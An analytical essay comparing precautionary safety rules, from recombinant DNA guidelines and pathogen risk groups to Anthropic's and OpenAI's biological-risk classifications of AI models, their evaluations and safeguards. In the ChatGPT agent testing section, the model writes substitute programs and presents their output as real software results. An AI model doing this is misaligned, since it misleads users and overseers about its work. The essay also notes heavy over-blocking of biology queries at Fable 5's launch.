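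The biosafety levels changed little as knowledge grew. On 10 February, CDC clarified its guidance, for example by specifying that the safety cabinet had to be certified. On 19 March, WHO repeated its advice on BSL-2 for diagnostic work in *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020). WHO made a more practical change on 13 May, adding recommendations for rapid tests that staff could run, with certain precautions, where they treated patients.

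In Europe the dispute was about the virus's formal risk group. On 14 May the European Commission, advised by a committee of national experts, decided not to put it in group 4. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2020) objected that the experts had relied on statistics for the general population, although healthcare workers faced far more exposure, and that nobody outside the committee knew what criterion it had used. Several political groups on the European Parliament's employment committee tabled an objection in favour of group 4, according to EUROGIP's *Directive on biological agents* (2020). On 11 June, Parliament and the Commission settled on group 3 with extra safeguards for workers. The result was Directive 2020/739, according to OSHwiki's *Biological agents*.

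The unions could have made a good case for group 4 from the wording of the law. In June 2020 the virus was spreading widely and had no vaccine, which matches the definition of group 4, and the rule for agents whose group is in doubt favours the higher group. The case for group 3 was that most infected people recovered, and that group 4 would have stopped most of the researchers studying the virus from working with it. Laboratories may work deliberately with a group 4 agent only at containment level 4, and few in Europe had such facilities. It is less clear what nurses would have gained from group 4, because the directive's provision on isolation units already covered patients with infections from either group.

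### Treating all blood as infectious

Hospitals adopted a broader default in the 1980s because of HIV and hepatitis B. They had previously taken special precautions only with the blood of patients known or suspected to be infected. But a carrier can look healthy, and the HIV test introduced in 1985 detected antibodies, which take weeks to appear after infection. In an emergency, staff are also exposed to a patient's blood before a laboratory can return a result. In 1987 the CDC therefore recommended that staff treat every patient's blood as potentially infectious, a policy that became known as universal precautions. In 1991 OSHA made it binding on American employers.

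The policy now covers much laboratory work. The CDC manual recommends BSL-2 for any human serum used as a test control, whatever its source, and OSHA applies its rule to cells freshly taken from human tissue.

Universal precautions are unusual among these defaults because they apply whatever a patient's test result. A patient who tests negative may have caught the virus too recently for the test to detect it, and the next patient's status is unknown anyway. A permanent rule is tolerable because gloves, gowns and careful handling of needles cost little per patient and do not prevent treatment. The CDC also limited the rule's scope, explaining in 1988 that universal precautions did not apply to sweat, tears or urine unless they contained visible blood.

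### Recombinant DNA: from the pause to Asilomar

Scientists working with recombinant DNA had to set precautions for organisms that did not yet exist. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

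In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria genes for toxins or for new types of antibiotic resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also urged caution about inserting animal DNA in general. They acknowledged that they were judging potential hazards with little experimental data.

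American biologists had already accepted a precaution of this kind. In the same year the National Cancer Institute set three levels of containment for work with animal tumour viruses, based on what the CDC manual calls the "hypothetical risk of cancer in humans".

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how recombinant DNA work could resume. They concluded that most of it should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each type of experiment, and that researchers should continue to defer a few of the most dangerous types. They expected their first risk estimates to be largely intuitive, and planned to start with strict containment and relax it as evidence accumulated.

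The meeting also developed the idea of biological containment. In addition to using physical barriers, researchers could work with weakened strains of bacteria. If a worker accidentally carried some out of the laboratory, the bacteria would be unlikely to survive or pass on the inserted DNA.

### The NIH guidelines of 1976

NIH turned the Asilomar conclusions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility. For *E. coli* they added three levels of biological containment. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which already survives poorly in the gut. An EK2 strain had further defects, and tests had to show that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under natural conditions. EK3 required confirmation of this in animals or people.

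Physical containment was meant to prevent spills. If a worker still spilled a millilitre of dense EK2 culture, only about ten of its roughly one billion bacteria would be expected to preserve the inserted DNA.

Researchers could trade one kind of containment for the other. For DNA from an animal virus, NIH required either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. NIH allowed the same choice for random fragments of DNA from primates, including humans, because the fragments might contain hidden viruses and human DNA seemed most likely to carry something that could harm people. DNA from other mammals needed P3 and EK2. NIH banned some experiments, including those with genes for potent toxins and any deliberate release into the environment.

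Most of these levels reflected a ranking of risks that seemed plausible. Nobody had measured the risk of putting mouse DNA into *E. coli*, or shown that monkey DNA was worse. The NIH committee had no data comparable to the toxicologists' databases.

### The polyoma experiments

Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH set out to test directly the most feared outcome, that *E. coli* could deliver a working tumour virus to an animal. They chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily, which made it a sensitive test, and is not known to harm people. Under NIH's own rules, the team had to work in a P4 laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

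The researchers inserted the complete polyoma DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and watched for signs of infection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. When the researchers cut the viral DNA back out of the bacterial DNA, it could cause infection again, so the bacteria had been carrying a complete and potentially active virus without delivering it in a form that could infect the mice.

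A second set of experiments used viruses that infect bacteria to carry the polyoma DNA. Material with two copies of the DNA joined end to end did infect some mice after injection, but it was far less infectious than polyoma itself. The researchers concluded that cloning the virus in *E. coli* K-12 reduced its infectivity by many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory that already handled the natural virus would face less danger from the cloned DNA.

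*Science* published both sets of results in March 1979. Most molecular biologists found them reassuring, but Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* later that year that the experiments had left some risks untested. They had a point, since the work covered one virus and a few carriers, and one arrangement of the DNA had caused infections. Results in mice are also weak evidence about a separate worry, that bacteria might make a harmful protein in the human gut. The experiments did refute the strong version of the original fear, that *E. coli* would make a tumour virus easier to catch.

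### The relaxations

At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease reviewed what a bacterium needs to cause an epidemic. It has to colonise the gut, resist the body's defences and spread to other people, and K-12 does these things badly or not at all. The participants concluded that inserting a piece of foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Many of them had spent their careers on gut infections, an expertise that had been scarce at Asilomar.

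NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages. A revision that took effect in January 1979, two months before the polyoma papers appeared, exempted some experiments and lowered the containment for many others. In January 1980 NIH moved most work in E. coli K-12 to P1, the lowest level of physical containment, and in 1981 it exempted most of that work. A year later it replaced the remaining prohibitions with requirements for prior review. By then two prominent biologists had proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH's advisory committee rejected the idea.

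Experiments with dangerous pathogens remained under stricter control. The guidelines still set requirements according to the pathogen's risk group, and they bind any institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research. A local biosafety committee must review every experiment that is not exempt. NIH had relaxed the rules where the evidence was good, mainly for a harmless and well-studied strain of bacteria, but not for everything that researchers might engineer.

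### Were the early rules excessive?

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Later experience partly supports his view. Researchers have since carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser of Asilomar, wrote 20 years after the conference that nobody had documented a public health hazard from the technique.

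The absence of accidents before 1979 is weak evidence that the rules were too strict, because the rules might have prevented them. The record after the rules were relaxed is much better evidence, because laboratories did far more experiments with far less containment and the feared epidemics still did not occur. For ordinary genes in K-12, the 1976 levels were much stricter than the hazard required.

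The rules also caused problems. In 1978 a Harvard team had to travel to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene. After weeks of work under awkward conditions, the researchers found that they had cloned rat insulin from a contaminated sample. A rival group working with the company Genentech built the human gene chemically, which NIH's rules treated more leniently, and succeeded that year. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers had used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, the kind of circumvention that the CDC associates with burdensome safeguards. They destroyed the resulting clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

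However, the scientists who wrote the 1976 rules did not have the 1979 results, and later research did not entirely dispel their reasons for concern. The CDC manual notes that several teams working with engineered agents have reported unexpected increases in virulence, and it recommends updating the risk assessment as the research progresses. The main mistake in the early rules was treating so many kinds of DNA as dangerous when the host was K-12, and experts on gut bacteria could have given better advice on this from the start.

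The delay in getting evidence deserves more criticism than the initial strictness. Scientists had proposed tests of the hazard by the time of Asilomar, but the polyoma results didn't appear until more than four years after the 1974 letter. The precautions caused part of the delay, because the team needed a P4 laboratory and an approved strain to test whether either was necessary. An AI developer that restricts access to a model could similarly delay the uplift trial that might justify lifting the restriction.

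### Did the rules win public acceptance?

Defenders of Asilomar, including Berg, have argued that the rules earned the public's trust and allowed research to continue. The history gives this some support. The pause lasted less than a year for most work, Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, and NIH kept its guidelines in place.

In the short term, though, the rules did not prevent a public fight. In the summer of 1976, weeks after NIH issued them, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. The council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend work that needed P3 or P4 and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with additional conditions, and the city made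 those terms law in February 1977.

The guidelines helped in Cambridge because residents had a detailed set of rules to examine and strengthen. But the scientists' assurance had not been enough. The city accepted the research only after people outside the profession had questioned it and gained some power to enforce the conditions. Asilomar had given the public no such role. Its organisers invited mostly molecular biologists and limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes. Nobody can know whether Congress would have acted if NIH had issued no rules, and by 1979 the new evidence about K-12 was also making legislation seem less urgent.

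## Claude Opus 4: safeguards applied because a threshold could not be ruled out

Anthropic's rule for AI models of uncertain risk resembled the European Union's rule for pathogens. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments first issued in September 2023, specifies safeguards for capability thresholds. The threshold in question in May 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic focuses on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic.

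Anthropic requires the ASL-3 safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold. When it released Opus 4, it explained that it also requires them for a model it has not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Inconclusive tests therefore lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance and began requiring an affirmative case for each model. It had come to think that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

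### Which models Anthropic cleared

Anthropic had released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under its baseline safeguards, ASL-2, after concluding that the model was far enough below the threshold. ASL-2 includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic theft. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected a model to come near the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not established that they were necessary. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed and expected the first version to need improvement.

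Anthropic made part of the decision before it had the results for Opus 4, and it gave two accounts of its reasons. In one, it chose to err on the side of caution, as its policy allowed. In the other, it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards after seeing Opus 4's results, so the policy required them. Anthropic could drop a voluntary precaution whenever it liked, but if the policy required the safeguards, it would first have to show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold.

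Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested and released alongside Opus 4, stayed at ASL-2.

### What the tests found

The closest thing to a direct test was an uplift trial that covered planning but not laboratory work. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the Sonnet 4 group and 63% for the Opus 4 group.

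Anthropic had judged that a fivefold improvement would create significant additional risk, and that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it close enough to the limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Sonnet 3.7's ratio had been 1.53. Every participant in the new trial made critical errors.

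Anthropic had good reason to distrust the ratio, because the groups were small and the scores varied widely. It reported the control group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. The same 63% would have been a 5.3-fold improvement over a control average of 12%, which is above the level considered dangerous, but only a 1.7-fold improvement over 38%, the same as Sonnet 4's.

| Test | Limits set by Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
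|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to control group | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First virology agent task | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second virology agent task | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

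The two virology agent tasks gave more cause for concern. A model succeeded at a task only if it completed every part accurately. Opus 4 scored above the upper limit on one task. Sonnet 4 scored between the lower and upper limits on both, which under Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation.

Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on the evidence as a whole, including the planning trial and expert opinion. Participants in the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one, which made the trial weaker evidence. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

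In the expert red-teaming, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic asked them whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, and they had no pass mark for deciding this. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Both models still made errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

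The remaining tests were mostly inconclusive. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of the 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the hand grading unreliable. Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so that test could no longer rule anything out. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three of four sets of general laboratory questions but was much worse at interpreting figures. No model completed a DNA design task from start to finish.

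The policy also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, which is for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The evidence on this was clearer, as all the models were clearly below the rule-out limit on four of six computational biology tasks, and an outside bioengineering expert found Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3, the stricter of the two levels Opus 4 might plausibly have needed.

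### What the ASL-3 safeguards do

Anthropic expects that a beginner using a chatbot to help make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Its safeguards therefore aim mainly to prevent sustained help, rather than to block every isolated fact that anyone could look up.

The classifiers are language models that work in real time. At first they blocked only a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden uses, harmless uses and permissible uses that come close to the forbidden ones. Slower programs check conversations afterwards, too late to stop an answer, but they are more accurate and help Anthropic estimate how often the classifiers block legitimate work.

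Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a reliable way to defeat the classifiers. Anthropic also pays specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for such methods, and it can often adjust the classifiers within ten days. It exempts some users from the blocking after checking that their organisation is legitimate, keeps its systems secure and has followed the usage policy.

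A separate set of more than 100 security controls protects the weights, because a thief could run the model without any classifiers. An employee who needs access to the weights must get temporary approval from a second person. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a slow enough connection would give the company time to notice a theft. About 5% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, at the low end of the 5–10% that the standard had anticipated.

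Anthropic acknowledged that these safeguards protect less against someone who needs only a little guidance, or who takes a route to a weapon that the company has not focused on. It also wrote that the risk itself was "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. It set no date for deciding and, unlike EPA's negotiated orders of the early 1990s, did not specify what evidence it would need.

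### Did the evidence support the decision?

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI on 13 June 2025, reviews the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. It argues that these tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Most of the public question sets had become too easy for the leading models. Companies described their other tests so briefly that outsiders could not tell what the results meant.

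The planning trial is Epoch AI's main example. Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric or explain how it had arrived at 2.8 and 5. The upper limit of 5 is also puzzling. The control group scored 25%, so if the highest possible score was 100%, even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold improvement. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too, since it would have required a score of 105%. On that reading, no result could have shown that the model was dangerous, although some results could have failed to reassure Anthropic.

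Anthropic says in its defence that some thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, and that it gave its complete assessment to its outside testers. Epoch AI accepts that some secrecy is probably justified, but points out that publishing the range of possible scores would hardly help anyone build a weapon. It also notes that companies have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find, because a worrying result brings extra work. It suggests giving more weight to third-party tests.

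Epoch AI also argues that written tests miss what sceptics consider the hardest parts of making a weapon, such as manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Anthropic had conceded in the system card that it was unsure how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theoretical knowledge, and it had funded longer studies of the question. Independent researchers have since run uplift trials in laboratories.

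Despite these criticisms, Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. The tests made it plausible that Opus 4 was dangerous, which was enough to apply ASL-3 under Anthropic's policy, even though they did not show that it was. The criticisms are more serious for models that companies have cleared, because outsiders who cannot tell what a test measures have little reason to accept a low score as proof of safety.

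By that standard, other companies did worse. Epoch AI counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found none published by four of the eight companies it examined. It considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI could say how o4-mini would have performed in a trial like Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it covered, although Epoch AI mentions an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

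### Did Anthropic weaken its commitments?

Another complaint was that Anthropic relaxed its promises just as they became burdensome. It issued version 2.2 of the policy on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4. In that version, the ASL-3 security standard covers employees in general, but a note excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who are the people best placed to steal a model. The note defines them as those who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

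Anthropic can reply that such employees still need a second person's approval and that the limits on outgoing data apply to them too. It also promised to strengthen its defences against insiders. This is at best a partial answer, because the standard is meant to stop criminal and terrorist groups from stealing the weights, and such a group could try to recruit an employee.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a larger change. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer commits the company unconditionally to the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less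 safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument is weak for the threshold that led to ASL-3. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had been able to apply ASL-3 unilaterally and at reasonable cost. In Version 3, it also promised to maintain or improve those safeguards for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. So the 2025 precaution, which Anthropic had said it might withdraw, became a lasting commitment for those models.

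The weaker promise matters more for the next threshold, which concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. ASL-3 was not designed to stop state-backed attackers.

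Version 3 also introduced regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, but it required outside review only if Anthropic had heavily redacted the report and the report covered a model that could greatly accelerate research. For the time being, Anthropic would judge a model's potential to accelerate research by its ability to do AI research, so a worrying result in biology would not by itself require a review.

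### Later Claude models

Anthropic released newer models before it had determined whether Opus 4 reached the ASL-3 threshold. For the next version, Opus 4.1, the biology section of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* put the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and listed the automated ASL-3 tests as additional. In February 2026, Anthropic was still unsure about the ASL-3 threshold, even after the laboratory trial it had supported.

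Anthropic now calls the two levels CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. In June 2026 it wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. It used the same words for Claude Opus 5 in July, judging that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. It gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

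The wording became firmer in September, when Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", though it was less sure elsewhere in the same system card. Not every new model got the higher classification. Anthropic thought, though it was uncertain, that Claude Sonnet 5 could give limited help to people otherwise unable to make such weapons.

As the lower classification became routine, deciding whether a model reached CB-2 became the difficult judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the Mythos 5.1 decision, explains that Anthropic now focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. In June, Anthropic found this much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced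 threat actors".

Those two conclusions are compatible, because in February Anthropic had reserved the threshold for weapons far worse than anything in past catastrophes. But the margin between them is narrow. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated the threshold by August. In September it described CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. That standard is more specific than "significantly help" and probably harder for a model to reach.

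Anthropic also began selling the same model in two forms. Fable, which is available to everyone, has strong safeguards in biology and computer security, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards and organisations must apply for access. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August. Anthropic kept the two forms for the models it released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

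Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The system card, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a 16-hour planning exercise like the one for Mythos 5.1. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5.

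These figures are opinions and estimates. The plans also had serious weaknesses, and none had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and exaggerated the originality of its minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

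Mowshowitz agreed that this modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model past CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how large an improvement would have. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

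## ChatGPT agent and later OpenAI models: treated as High without proof

Two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI put stronger biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent without having shown that it needed them. OpenAI had no rule like Anthropic's that required this for a model it could not clear, and instead cited the trend in its models' capabilities. It has since classified GPT-5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as High too.

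### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High, the lower one, if it could give novices with a basic technical background enough help to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to suitable equipment, it could make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human involvement. If a model is Critical, the April 2025 version commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

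OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a given capability level. It can follow these with slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for more research, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's list of possible outcomes, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't include treating a model as High while the question stays open. The nearest provision is a promise to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal determination.

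### The warning of June 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. Two months earlier, it had written in the framework that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks without safeguards. Its reasoning model o3 was still below High in June. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives had told the news site Axios to expect models to reach High soon. The article called High the company's highest risk tier, but Critical is above it.

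OpenAI said it would not wait for proof because its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone might make a weapon. It also thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It was funding laboratory uplift trials on harmless tasks and preparing safeguards in the meantime.

Early versions of those safeguards were already running on o3 and other models below the threshold. Monitors blocked suspicious answers and passed cases to automated and then human reviewers, who could suspend an account. OpenAI used this period to improve the monitors and fix problems in the human review. By July it had most of what a High classification required, which probably made the decision much easier than for a company starting from nothing.

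### The argument from small steps

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which uses a model from the same family as o3, on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it improved slightly on earlier models that were already close to the threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that each recent gain might look minor on its own, but believed that several together could take a model over the threshold.

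Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 100 points, each new model gains 2 points, and a test is accurate to within 5. A model at exactly 100 could score anywhere from 95 to 105, so its score would not show that it had crossed the threshold, and it would be only slightly more capable than its predecessor. Only a score above 105 would prove that a model had crossed. If every score were exactly right, the first one above 105 would come three releases later, from a model at 106. By then the developer would have sold three dangerous models with ordinary safeguards.

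The reasoning depends on successive improvements adding up in the ability that matters. A model can get better at finding obscure papers without getting better at telling a beginner why an experiment failed. The argument also doesn't determine which release should be the first classified as High. OpenAI had left o3 below High in June, although it now described its earlier models as on the cusp, and a similar case could be made for acting one model sooner or later. That is acceptable for a safety margin, which has to start somewhere, but the classification of ChatGPT agent is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's caution than of a change in the model.

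### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

The test results were mixed. In one test, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent 108 published laboratory protocols with serious errors, described the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs had answered the same questions, with a median score of 42% and a score of 54% for their consensus answers. ChatGPT agent did better than any earlier model but worse than the median scientist. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3, just above the scientists' median, but lowered that figure after further work to exclude answers the model could have found online.

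Another test covered tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. Earlier models had also passed the 63% mark, so ChatGPT agent's result was not evidence of a new ability. On virology troubleshooting, ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors.

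ChatGPT agent's clearest improvement over o3 was in searching the literature. SecureBio picked ten very hard biology questions that depended on finding particular publications. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If ChatGPT agent had also had a 15% chance on each question, it would have got four or more right only about one time in 20, so the difference is probably real. But SecureBio chose the questions partly because o3 usually got them wrong, so they don't show how far apart the two models were in general. ChatGPT agent failed the 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio tried.

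Some of the testing went wrong. While SecureBio was running two other question sets, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search, and it then scored below o3. In a separate task, the model could not install protein-design software, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the software's own.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. It answered questions nearly as well as a specialist but was less reliable on tasks that required tools. The experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement.

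Inexperienced users, such as undergraduates who know some biology, would still need practical skills and the judgement to tell good advice from bad. The model gave wrong details that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

These opinions don't settle whether the model had High capability. The High threshold concerns novices, who stood to gain less from the model than trained users. But OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background as a novice, and nobody had measured how many of them would give up after a serious mistake.

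### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High, again without definitive evidence. This time the tests showed hardly any gain in capability. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), SecureBio reports that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had left below High. The new model scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with o3's 42.0%, and 53.7% on a test about human pathogens, compared with o3's 58.3%. On OpenAI's own test of tacit knowledge, o3 still scored highest.

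Another reason for caution, which these scores did not capture, was that GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on general factual questions. The experts had expected wrong details, among other things, to hold back users of ChatGPT agent, so a model that knows no more biology but makes fewer mistakes could still be more useful to a novice. OpenAI did not make this argument and mainly referred back to its decision on ChatGPT agent.

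By July 2026 OpenAI had a more regular procedure. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes four tests for High, each with an indicative threshold based on expert scores. The GPT-5.6 models exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that they should be "precautionarily treated as High". It added that "additional validation from wet-lab uplift studies may ultimately change this conclusion". It used nearly the same words about GPT-6 Astra in September.

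The table gives the best score among the GPT-5.6 models and two scores for Astra. Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6, best model | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
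| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1% (refusals counted as correct) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but two of those passes are weak evidence. It passed the tacit knowledge test only because the adjustment counted refusals, which raised its score from the equivalent of 38 right answers out of 60 to 54. OpenAI also suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols have become too easy to distinguish between models, and may retire both. That would leave one test that Astra passes comfortably and one that it fails.

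Results on the test it fails somewhat weaken the argument from small steps. No OpenAI model from ChatGPT agent to Astra has reached 54% on the published protocols, even with refusals counted as correct. Test conditions varied somewhat between releases, but new models made little visible progress on this test in more than a year.

### Has OpenAI replaced precaution with a finding?

OpenAI describes Astra's capability level inconsistently in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the safety assessment overview, it says it has "determined" that the model reaches High in biology and chemistry. In the biology section, next to the results, it says only that it is treating Astra as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies might change this. The second statement fits the evidence better, and a reader who saw only the overview would wrongly think OpenAI had established that Astra reaches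 High.

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity, and by the release in September it had concluded that the model met that threshold. In one test built from recently disclosed software flaws, Astra had found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported before. Finding unknown flaws is part of what the Critical threshold describes, so OpenAI could observe the ability directly on computers within weeks. It has not reached a similar conclusion about biology, where confirming High capability would require observing novices working in a laboratory.

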